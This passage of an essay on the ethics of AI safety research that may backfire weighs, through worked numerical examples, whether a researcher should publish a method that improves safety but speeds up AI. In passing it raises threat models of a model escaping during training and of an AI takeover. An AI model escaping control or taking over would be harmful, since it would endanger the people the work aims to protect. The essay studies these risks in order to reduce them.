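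The engineer who trains a powerful model is closer to the harm than the researcher, because the model itself may kill people. If it escapes during training, it could do so without anyone deciding to release it. The engineer therefore has less claim to a reduced weight, and a high weight can rule out her work even when her company makes the world safer. In the earlier example of two invented labs, the careful lab's presence in the race cut the overall risk from 20% to 9.5%. Its own AI accounts for 3.5 points of the remaining risk, and it prevents 14 points of risk from its reckless rival. Since 14 is four times 3.5, a weight above 4 would rule out competing, although competing more than halves the risk.

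A funder is further from the harm than a researcher, because the researcher and the companies both make choices after she pays. But she can set conditions, and because she sees the results of many projects, she may foresee more than any one researcher. If she stops funding a project, it may also be unclear whether she causes any resulting harm or allows it. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on doing and allowing, describes a financial adviser who wrongly thinks you want to donate enough to save a life, and you phone to stop him as he is about to send the money. It isn't obvious whether you have killed someone or let them die.

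The weight a funder gives to harm she causes can affect whether she should start or cancel a safety grant. Suppose she uses a weight of 1.5 and thinks a project has a 45% chance of lowering the risk and a 55% chance of raising it by the same amount. She shouldn't start funding it. But if it is already running and cancelling it counts as doing harm, she shouldn't cancel it either, because 1.5 × 45 is more than 55. It is hard to believe that she should continue a project she expects to raise the risk on balance just because she has already started funding it. Funders should probably give a project's harms the same weight relative to its benefits whether they are deciding to start it or to stop it.

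### When the victims are also the beneficiaries

*Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* raises a more basic doubt about harm weights. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she doesn't arrive soon. In one version, she passes Wilfred, who is injured and will die unless she stops. In the other, he is stuck on a narrow bridge and she can get across only by running him over. Most of us think she may leave him in the first version but must give up her own life in the second. The essay points out that Wilfred loses the same thing either way and has no reason to care whether she kills him or lets him die. It is then hard to see why that difference should require Maria to die.

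The same objection applies more strongly to the researcher. With a harm weight of 2, she must withhold her method to avoid the risk of killing people, even though this leaves every living person with a 10% risk of dying in the catastrophe instead of 9.8%.

A defender of giving extra weight to the harm one causes can point to the ambulance again, since it would be wrong for the town to buy it even though it improves everyone's prospects. But the ambulance that kills one person saves others, whereas nobody gains if publishing backfires and causes human extinction. The researcher's decision is therefore more like a doctor's choice of a risky treatment for a single patient, where we mostly ask whether the treatment is likely to help and whether the patient agrees.

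This defence fails when some people are harmed and gain nothing. If publishing raised the risk for 100 million people under a repressive government, as in the earlier example, it would cause 300,000 expected deaths among them and save 15.8 million expected lives elsewhere. The 100 million are in the same position as the walker on the path. Even so, the benefit is more than 50 times the harm, so giving the harm 5 or 10 times as much weight would still permit publishing.

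The essay doesn't reject practical reasons for rules against harm, such as human fallibility. A researcher who is probably too optimistic about her own method might reasonably demand better than even odds. But if she has already lowered her estimate to allow for her optimism, then for the same reason giving extra weight to the harm she might cause would count that optimism twice.

### Which versions forbid safety work

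| Version of the asymmetry | Publishing, at 60 to 40 | A typical project, at 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Never risk doing harm | Forbidden | Forbidden, along with almost everything else |
| Give every harm we cause the same extra weight | Forbidden above a weight of 1.5 | Forbidden above about 1.04 |
| Give extra weight only if the act raises someone's risk of that kind of harm | Permitted if it lowers everyone's risk | Permitted on the same condition |
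| Give extra weight only to harm we intend or use as a means | Permitted | Permitted |

Many people who accept constraints also think that enough good can override them. They would not kill one person to save five, but they would to save a million. Whether this helps the researcher depends on what counts as enough. In expectation, publishing saves 16 million more lives than are lost because of it, which sounds like enough. But it saves only one and a half lives for each life lost, and most people think that even saving five doesn't justify running over the walker. The ratio seems the better guide, because if the difference were what mattered, any project with high enough stakes would escape the constraint, however poor its odds.

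Only the second version in the table would stop most AI safety work, and it is the least convincing for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because it treats the people the work might harm as separate from those it might help. The third version avoids that mistake and still protects people who would only lose from the work. For the shared risk of extinction, a weight close to 1 is therefore reasonable, at least for researchers and funders whose work leaves the dangerous decisions to others.

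The harm weight should be higher for misuse. With a weight of 5, publishing could be justified only if it raised the chance of an equally bad worldwide dictatorship by at most 0.04 percentage points, rather than 0.2.

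## Whether caution means acting or holding back

Caution could equally be a reason for a researcher to publish her method or to withhold it, because the world faces a 10% risk of catastrophe if she does nothing. Even if she gives little extra weight to the harm she might cause, she may still want to withhold the method, because "better safe than sorry" sounds like advice to leave things alone.

### The precautionary principle

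The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Its supporters point to cases like asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the danger while the link with lung disease was unproven. By the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

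The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a strong form at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under that form, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof.

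In the publication case, the weak form leaves open whether the researcher should publish. It means only that she can't refuse merely because she isn't certain that her method will help, or dismiss the danger of speeding up AI merely because nobody has proved it.

The strong form tells her neither to publish nor to withhold, since publishing might raise the risk to 11%, and withholding might leave it at 10% when publishing would have cut it to 9%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that the strong form "leads in no direction at all" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In *Precautions & nature* he added that it seems helpful only to people who look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. He thought no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions.

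The objection is less damaging when the proposed activity is building more powerful AI. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) describes the typical use of the principle as a choice between a short-term gain, often for someone influential, and a harm that is uncertain or distant. Training a more powerful model fits that description much better than safety research does. Stopping all such training would also do harm, for example by delaying medical discoveries, but it would be strange to treat that harm as equal to human extinction. Placing the burden of proof on the company building a model also gives it a reason to study the model, whereas it may be better off not studying a model that is presumed safe until proven otherwise.

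### Choosing by the worst case

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, defended a narrower version based on the maximin rule, under which we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is too timid for general use. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the chance of getting 5 is only 1%. Gardiner would therefore apply it only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

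1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The publication case doesn't fit, because the cautious option has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and neither publishing nor withholding does. A catastrophe could follow whether or not she publishes, so the worst outcomes are equally bad.

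She could get a different answer by treating the levels of risk as the outcomes. Publishing could raise the risk to 11%, while withholding would leave it at 10%, so maximin would favour withholding. But a risk matters because of what it may lead to, so an 11% risk that never turns into a catastrophe is better than a 9% risk that does.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so we learn little from such cases about what to do when precautions require large sacrifices or are unreliable.

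Maximin also ignores the benefits that people forgo by holding back. The encyclopedia gives the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical may save the lake, but it may be useless or unnecessary, and it harms animals that drink the water. The death of the lake would be a loss of 12 units and the harm to animals a loss of 5. At worst, adding the chemical loses 17 units and leaving the lake alone loses 12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. The minimax regret rule instead compares each choice with the best one that could have been made. Adding the chemical when it doesn't help loses 5 units more than leaving the lake alone. Failing to add it when it would have worked loses 7 more than adding it, so this rule favours adding it. Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, while other writers prefer the regret rule because it counts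 missed benefits. For the researcher, the regret rule gives a tie, since she could miss a one-point reduction in risk or cause a one-point increase.

### A precaution that does not condemn itself

Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, which has two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that meet the first requirement, we should choose those with smaller downsides. To apply his approach, we set a safety target and count missing it as the harm. We then require as little evidence of that harm as we can without the advice contradicting itself.

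Suppose the target is a risk below 10%. The researcher will certainly miss it if she withholds and has a 40% chance of missing it if she publishes. A rule against any option that might miss the target would forbid both, which is the problem Sunstein describes. If the rule forbids only options with more than a 40% chance of missing it, she should publish.

But if the target is only to keep the chance of catastrophe from exceeding 10%, withholding always meets it, while publishing may not. The choice therefore depends largely on who sets the target, and it is hard to see why anyone would consider a 10% chance good enough.

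Steel's version is more useful when the researcher has other options. In the earlier variation, she can publish only the detection part of her method, which lowers the risk by 0.3 points and so meets either target. The consistency requirement gives her a good reason to look for such a precaution before choosing between two dangerous options.

### Caution about how the world goes

She might think that a very risk-averse person would withhold the method. Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) sets out a theory on which people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. A risk-averse person might square a 10% chance of success and count it as 1%. That person would then choose a nearly certain career as a lawyer over a 10% chance of becoming a successful musician, even if they valued success in music ten times as much.

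Now let avoiding catastrophe be worth 1 and catastrophe 0. Publishing gives a 90.2% chance of avoiding catastrophe and withholding gives 90%. The risk-averse person squares those chances, which gives 0.8136 for publishing and 0.81 for withholding, so they publish too. If these are the only two possible outcomes, anyone who prefers a higher chance of avoiding catastrophe will publish, however risk-averse they are.

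This is a simple case of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Someone who chooses the dominated option must therefore have a reason other than dislike of a bad world. A large harm weight is one such reason, and others may be doubts about the probabilities or concern for her own record.

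### Caution about one's own record

Difference-making risk aversion is reluctance to risk that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. Publishing the method has about a 0.6% chance of averting a catastrophe, a 0.4% chance of causing one, and a 99% chance of making no difference to whether one happens. If she withholds it, she can be sure she did not cause a catastrophe by publishing.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to go better. In their example, two people see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to save the child, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. A researcher who would rather see companies adopt her own method than a rival's better one makes the same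 mistake.

The paper's main argument uses a coin flip. The figures represent how good the world will be. Option B gets a bonus of 1 here, though the paper allows any small amount.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference the person makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Someone who hates the thought of achieving nothing will choose A. But A gives the world an even chance of 20 or 10, while B gives it an even chance of 21 or 10. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who only wants the world to go well should choose B. Preferring A can mean giving up a lot of good. A person who values her contribution at its square root would choose A unless B raised the world's value above 40 on tails.

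The attitude can also make a group do less good than it could. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, say a tenth as bad as a death. The risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one of their projects will succeed. Each dislikes the chance of saving nobody, so both choose the safe project, and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four people for certain.

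Greaves and colleagues accept that purely benevolent people can fail in similar ways, for example if they can't communicate or have different beliefs about the facts. But Rio and Renzo have the same information, and both know that the risky pair of projects is better. Only their concern for their individual records keeps them from choosing it.

### Defences of the concern with one's record

One defence is that people want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who pays for bed nets has probably saved someone, whereas a donor who tries to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference and may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues think this explains the attitude but doubt that it is a justification, because it makes little sense for someone who finds meaning in benevolence to seek it by acting less benevolently. Their reply is convincing when lives depend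 on the choice, but less so for someone choosing between two equally useful jobs, who may reasonably take the one where she can see the results.

A more practical defence is that people who are afraid of doing harm may avoid terrible mistakes, such as committing fraud to raise money for a good cause. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, mentions this argument and sympathises with the attitude, but thinks there may be better ways to avoid such mistakes. He raises three objections to the standard version, which compares every action with a fixed default such as doing nothing:

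- It gives inaction a special status, which someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to do.
- It can lead to paralysis, much as extra weight on harm can. Going out may cause a tornado, and the equal chance that it prevents one doesn't fully make up for that.
- It can make you unwilling to talk other people out of taking risks, because stopping them may lose a large benefit.

St Jules's last objection resembles the case of the funder who should neither start nor cancel the same grant. If the researcher counts a loss she causes twice as heavily as a gain, publishing scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so she doesn't publish. But if she were already about to publish, a colleague with the same attitude wouldn't try to persuade her to stop, because that would score 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8.

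St Jules proposes several fixes. One is to measure the difference in both directions. Publishing scores −0.2 against withholding, and withholding scores −0.8 against publishing, so publishing comes out ahead. Another is to shrink very large gains and losses alike. A one-point gain and a one-point loss then still count equally, so publishing comes out ahead because it has a 60% chance of helping. He also suggests comparing the two options' worst outcomes, then their next worst, and so on, regardless of which events produce them. This rules out stochastically dominated options.

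All three repairs favour publishing, so they remove the support that the standard version gave to holding back. But they have drawbacks. Comparing outcomes by rank means giving up the natural idea that my contribution is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without me. Some of his other proposals let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available.

### Aversion to uncertain probabilities

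Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and it gives the researcher a better reason to hold back than risk aversion does.

If her evidence supports any chance of helping from 40% to 70%, publishing gives a risk between 9.6% and 10.2%. Suppose withholding leaves it at 10%. Someone who judges each option by the worst figure in its range will withhold, because 10.2% is worse than 10%. Someone less extreme takes a weighted average of the best and worst figures, and withholds only if the worst figure gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

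Stochastic dominance doesn't rule this out, since withholding is better at some probabilities in the range. But the 10% is no firmer than the other figures. Greaves and colleagues call the risk of extinction "extremely ambiguous" and see no particular reason to think trying to reduce it adds to the ambiguity.

Suppose the risk without publication could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. If the method has the same range of effects wherever the true figure lies, withholding still has the lower worst-case risk, at 20% against 20.2% for publishing. The comparison depends on whether the method is more likely to help when the risk is greater.

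| What makes the high estimate high | Worst figure if she withholds | Worst figure if she publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Models ignore instructions, so the method has a 70% chance of helping | 20% | 19.6% |
| Companies move too fast, so the method has a 40% chance of helping | 20% | 20.2% |

On the first view, even the most ambiguity-averse person should publish, and on the second she should withhold. The researcher can learn more from the pessimists' reasons than from how pessimistic they are.

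For a person who is averse to ambiguity about her own contribution, caution always seems to mean holding back, because doing nothing makes a difference of exactly zero. This aversion can also harm a group. Suppose two people bet on the same draw from an urn, one on red and one on black. A winning bet saves 10 lives if the urn's mix of colors is known and 10.5 if it is unknown. Both people may prefer the known urn, although one of them is sure to win with either, so the unknown urn would save more lives.

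### Futures worse than extinction

Aversion to risk in the world can matter once there are more than two possible outcomes. Buchak argues that if we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should choose for them as if they disliked it as much as a reasonable person could. Since climate policy affects people whose attitudes we can't know, she concludes that we should accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, her approach counts the costs of those limits. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to ambiguity.

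Suppose the world will be worth −100 if disaster strikes, 0 if things stay ordinary and 100 if something wonderful happens. A donor could make the ordinary outcome slightly better, cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, or raise the chance of something wonderful by one point, and each would add one unit in expectation. On Buchak's theory, a risk-averse donor should prefer to cut the chance of disaster, because that makes the worst outcome less likely. Many people give to global health instead of extinction prevention because they dislike risk, but that reasoning works only if the risk they mean is that their gift will make no difference.

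Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds that even modest risk aversion can favour extinction over survival if one possible future is worse than extinction. In his model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. Ordinary expected value strongly favours survival, because happiness is 100 times as likely. But Pettigrew considers someone who would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species of bird than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. That degree of risk aversion gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, so extinction scores better than survival.

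Pettigrew argues that less cautious people might have to accept this too. In his example, a climber leading seven others, all roped together, must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would rather turn back and five would go on. He thinks she should turn back, because the views of the more cautious should count for more when a choice could seriously injure everyone.

Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to reject his assumptions instead, and he takes no position himself. For the birdwatcher's attitude to risk, the result reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed. His model also counts only total happiness, so it leaves out the objection, found in most moral views, to killing people who want to live.

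In the model, risk aversion can be a reason for the researcher to withhold her work if publishing it makes an outcome worse than extinction more likely, but not if the only risk is that the work fails. Suppose a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be as much worse than extinction as extinction is worse than a good future. If she withholds, the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of dictatorship is 1%. If she publishes, they are 9.8% and 1.1%. The two options have the same expected value, but someone who squares the probabilities should narrowly prefer withholding.

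### When waiting keeps options open

If the researcher can't decide whether to publish a method, she may prefer to wait, because she can't withdraw it once it is published. Waiting preserves option value, which is the benefit of being able to choose later, when she may know more.

Even if she expects to learn something that matters, waiting has option value only if publishing will still be useful by then. A company may train its next model in the meantime, and a method published afterwards can't make that model safer. In that case, waiting loses an option as permanently as publishing does. Under Steel's version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty also can't justify continual delay, and this applies to safety methods as much as to bans on chemicals.

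It also matters who will hold the option. If the researcher keeps her method and decides later, she can decline to use it, so keeping the choice open can hurt her only through the delay, a leak or pressure to choose badly. An option given to somebody else can easily do harm. Karnofsky makes this point about policy in the interview excerpted in *Quotes*. Charities and companies that don't know what to do often try to keep their options open, but he says that giving a government the power to go either way is "not a neutral intervention", because nobody knows who will be in office when it is used or what they will want.

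Suppose campaigners win a law that lets a government halt the training of any AI model. There is a 50% chance that no government ever uses it, a 30% chance that one stops a reckless project and lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a 20% chance that one stops a careful lab and raises the risk by two points. The law raises the expected risk by 0.1 points. If the campaigners could decide how to use the power, the law would lower the expected risk by at least 0.3 points.

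Advocates of such a law can't defend it by saying it only creates an option. They need to estimate how future governments would use it, just as they would estimate the effects of any other project that might backfire. If the expected benefits and harms are close, they could write the law so that the power expires after a few years or applies only to models that have failed a specified test.

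## Deciding alongside others and limiting the damage of a mistake

The researcher may not be the only person who can publish her method. Suppose five groups have each discovered it, and it would do harm. Each group has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it as good. If they all act on their own judgement, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% if only one group had the method.

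The unilateralist's curse arises when several people want to do good and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Whoever has the most favourable view of the step will take it, and that view is usually too favourable, even if the group is right on average. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought that a few "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

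The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a step. If five fund managers must all approve a grant, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the group will reject 67% of good projects. AI companies face both versions of the problem, since any one of them can release a dangerous model or spoil a joint slowdown by refusing to take part. A company that rejects a slowdown its rivals would accept therefore has as much reason to doubt its judgment as a company that wants to release a model its rivals would hold back.

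### Allowing for other people's judgement

The simplest remedy is for the groups to share evidence, since they may disagree only because they know different things. But the researcher may not know who the other groups are, and describing the method to them may be the disclosure she worries about.

She can also correct her estimate without talking to anyone. Her decision matters most if every other group holds back, so she should estimate how likely the method is to help, assuming the others examined it and decided against publishing. If there is one other group and it judges such questions correctly 80% of the time, her 60% estimate should fall to 27%. If that group is right only 60% of the time, her estimate should fall to 50%, which is her break-even probability. Silence is weaker evidence than a decision not to publish, because the other group may still be working on the method or may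 be keeping it for profit.

When people still disagree, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person keep their own opinion but let the group decide. If the five groups hold a majority vote, the chance that they release the harmful method falls from 67% to about 6%. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut it to 20%. The paper recommends following existing laws and institutions where they prevent the curse, and voting where they don't. A group that can't arrange a vote can publish only if it thinks a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed the dangers. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

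It also matters who votes. A vote among the companies able to build a frontier model would leave out everyone who never acquired that ability because they thought building one was wrong. The paper raises this problem but doesn't resolve it, and it also leaves open whether everyone affected should have a say.

### Shared errors, whistleblowers and conformity

The 67% figure is correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same papers and would all make the same mistake, the chance that someone publishes is only 20%. But a majority vote would then also be wrong 20% of the time, so it would not reduce the risk.

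When someone asks several AI models for criticism, their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong on about five questions in 100 million if their errors were independent, but on about 1.5% of questions if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that if advisers' errors are more alike when a proposal is bad, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that it is good. For example, a persuasive paper with a hidden flaw might fool every model.

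A second objection is that the remedy would have silenced whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that an imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. A better answer, from a commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, is that many of those colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. The argument for deferring to a group depends on its members judging the common good. Colleagues with salaries and shares at stake may not be doing that, so an employee who wants to warn the public about an AI company shouldn't treat their silence as a vote against her. A warning also leaves other people to judge for themselves, unlike the publication of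 a dangerous method.

The essay argues that most fields already have too much conformity. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it. They suggest that we may remember dissenters who were right more easily than those who were wrong. They also suggest that scientists have less reason to conform than they once did, because they now win prizes for being first.

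Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse is most dangerous when nothing later will catch the mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if she suspects side effects, because later stages of testing exist to find them. Armstrong lists rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as the dangerous cases, and says that future AI is all three. Another commenter on the essay gives the best summary, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The researcher should take the curse seriously before an irreversible release, but it gives her no reason to withhold an unpopular opinion.

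### Safeguards and what they cost

**Asking informed critics.** Researchers who consult critics should include someone who expects the work to do harm. Armstrong criticises flu researchers for relying on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities when they made viruses more dangerous. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a paper on organisations that combine people and AI agents, recommends recording each adviser's judgement before discussion, to distinguish independent agreement from copying. Asking critics takes time and risks a leak. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the method, the chance that it gets out is 18% with ten readers and 6% with three, so three well-chosen critics are probably better than ten.

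**Restricted or staged release.** The researcher could give the method to a few organisations under an agreement, see how they use it, and then decide whether to release it more widely. Restricting release gives outside researchers less chance to find the method's faults, gives the chosen organisations more power, and may make the method less useful. At her 60% estimate, a restricted release that halves the possible harm is better than open publication only if it keeps at least two-thirds of the possible benefit.

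**Choosing work that helps safety more than capability.** People in the field call this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A project with half the 0.95-point safety gain of the researcher's method, and no effect on speed, would cut the risk by 0.475 points, more than twice her method's net reduction.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want a programme of "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone precise control over what a model does. They also favour measures that should reduce both takeover and misuse, such as independent risk assessments before release and clear legal liability for harm. Such work may be harder to fund because companies benefit less from it, and passing a law takes longer than writing a paper.

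Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that every technical paper on alignment include a short dual-use statement, assessing whether the method makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. Such a statement takes little effort, but that also makes it easy to write a superficial one. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the impact statements that the NeurIPS conference required in 2020. It found that most authors discussed their work's effects superficially and emphasised the good ones. In 2026 the ICML conference still told authors that a standard sentence would often be enough.

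A useful statement would have to include something that could embarrass its author. For example, the researcher could write that a government with access to a model's weights could use her method to make the model follow orders more reliably, and that she hasn't tested whether it would then refuse illegal ones. She should leave out details that would help someone use the method this way.

**Stopping conditions.** A person who has spent two years on a project will find it hard to admit that it is backfiring, so she should write down beforehand what would make her stop and give the list to someone who can hold her to it. Suppose the researcher shows her method to several companies and decides not to publish if any of them plans to bring a release forward. She thinks there is a 40% chance of seeing this sign if the method would do harm, and a 20% chance if it would help. Her rule loses 0.12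 points of expected benefit through false alarms and avoids 0.16 points of expected harm. The expected reduction in risk grows from 0.2 points to 0.24, a small gain that would be larger with a more reliable sign.

### The review of risky pathogen research

Biologists have faced the same kind of decision for much longer. In gain-of-function research, they alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or more transmissible, partly to design vaccines before a similar one evolves naturally. If the altered pathogen escapes, it could cause the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

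On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy on high-risk life sciences research that replaces one from 2024. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, the government will no longer fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Everyone involved in a project must attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work can proceed, and an independent body will evaluate potentially dangerous research. Scientists must also keep checking their own work for prohibited research after it starts, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November.

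The new rules address one known failure, the reliance on funding agencies to review work they wanted to support, but may not fix the others. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the policy, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter regulation. He says the policy could be both too lax and too strict in practice. Scientists complain that its wording is too vague for them to tell in advance whether an experiment breaks it. The government had already paused about 40 projects in 2025, and they remain paused. Roughly half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that banning broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

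Privately funded work is also outside the policy for now, though officials are considering further rules. This gap would matter much more in AI, where private companies build the most powerful models, so a rule that applied only to government grants would miss nearly all of the dangerous work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology but doesn't ban it.

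AI safety funders could still borrow the better parts of biology's approach. A grant-maker could require applicants to explain in writing how their work might speed up dangerous AI, and pay outsiders who had no part in choosing the project to review the answer. The grant-maker would need a specific list of effects to look for, since vague wording has caused much of the trouble in biology. It should also count the good projects that its reviewers stop, because otherwise they will hear only about the accidents they allowed.

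### When the work seems to be backfiring

Some signs can appear while there is still time to respond:

- Companies adopt the part of the work that improves their products and ignore the part that makes them safer.
- A company releases a model it had held back and gives the work as a reason.
- Lobbyists cite the work as evidence that regulation can wait.
- Most of the people who build on the work, or whom it trained, now work on capabilities.
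- The work spreads, but the failures it was meant to prevent are as common as before.

One sign can change the decision. If the sign is twice as likely when the method does harm as when it helps, the researcher's probability that the method helps falls from 60% to 43%, below her break-even probability.

She should then stop adding to the harm. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, but left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

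But stopping can make things worse. If companies have already used the researcher's method to speed up, withdrawing support for it won't recover the lost months, and fixing its remaining faults may do only good. The researcher should ask what continuing would do from now on. Before she stops, she should also warn people who rely on the work, just as a rescuer who can't finish a rescue should warn the people relying on it.

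She should disclose a problem as soon as she has a serious reason for concern, even if she isn't sure. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, requires laboratories working with modified genetic material to report significant accidents within thirty days, and at once if someone may have been exposed in a high-containment laboratory (NIH, 2026). The researcher could follow a similar rule and tell companies and regulators at once if she finds that her method hides dangerous behaviour in models already in use. If publishing the details would help people exploit the fault, she should tell the developers first and set a date for telling everyone else. She may lose her next grant for disclosing a problem, so funders should promise in advance not to punish disclosure.

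Repair means undoing as much of the damage as she can, for example by correcting the paper, building a test for the fault, or helping a regulator understand it. She deserves less blame if she took reasonable care and was unlucky than if she ignored the warnings, but either way she knows more about the problem than almost anyone else, which gives her a strong reason to help fix it. Rotblat later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

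### The publication case, test by test

The researcher can now put open publication through all eight steps of the decision.

| Test | Verdict on open publication | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it speed up dangerous AI? | Yes, by an expected 1.5 months | A company is about to release an equally profitable method anyway |
| Does it excuse racing, divert effort or aid misuse? | Somewhat, but not enough to rule it out | Reassured companies take more risks and cut her chance of helping to 50%, or publishing raises the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by more than 0.2 points |
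| Does it lower the risk on balance? | Yes, from 10% to 9.8% | Her chance of helping is below 50%, or each lost month adds more than 0.63 points of risk |
| What if no single estimate is defensible? | With a range of 40–70%, she may publish or withhold | Better evidence narrows the range to 52–70%, so she should publish |
| Does a duty of rescue require it? | No, but it permits it | She has strong evidence for 60% and no safer option, which comes close to making it a duty |
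| Does extra weight on harm forbid it? | No, if the weight is close to 1 | The weight is above 1.5 |
| Does caution forbid it? | No, because publishing gives a better chance of avoiding catastrophe | She is averse to uncertain probabilities, and the risk is highest if companies are moving too fast |
| Does it take account of others with the same choice? | Yes, if no other group has judged the method harmful | An independent group that is right more than 60% of the time has judged it harmful |

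Most of the reversals depend on how likely she is to help. Moral theory matters less here than whether companies would use the method to make existing models safer or to release new ones sooner.

Suppose instead that she can give the method only to companies that agree to use it on models they have already committed to releasing. This halves the possible harm, so if the method backfires, the risk rises to 10.5% instead of 11%. The possible benefit stays the same.

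| Test | Verdict on restricted release | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it speed up dangerous AI? | Yes, by an expected 1.1 months | The same as before |
| Does it excuse racing, divert effort or aid misuse? | Less, since it lowers the risk by 0.25 points even if her chance of helping falls to 50% | The chosen companies gain so much power that the chance of an equally bad dictatorship rises by more than 0.4 points |
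| Does it lower the risk on balance? | Yes, from 10% to 9.6% | Her chance of helping is below 33%, or each lost month adds more than 0.86 points |
| What if no single estimate is defensible? | Release is better than withholding across the whole range of 40–70% | The restriction also cuts the possible benefit by more than a quarter |
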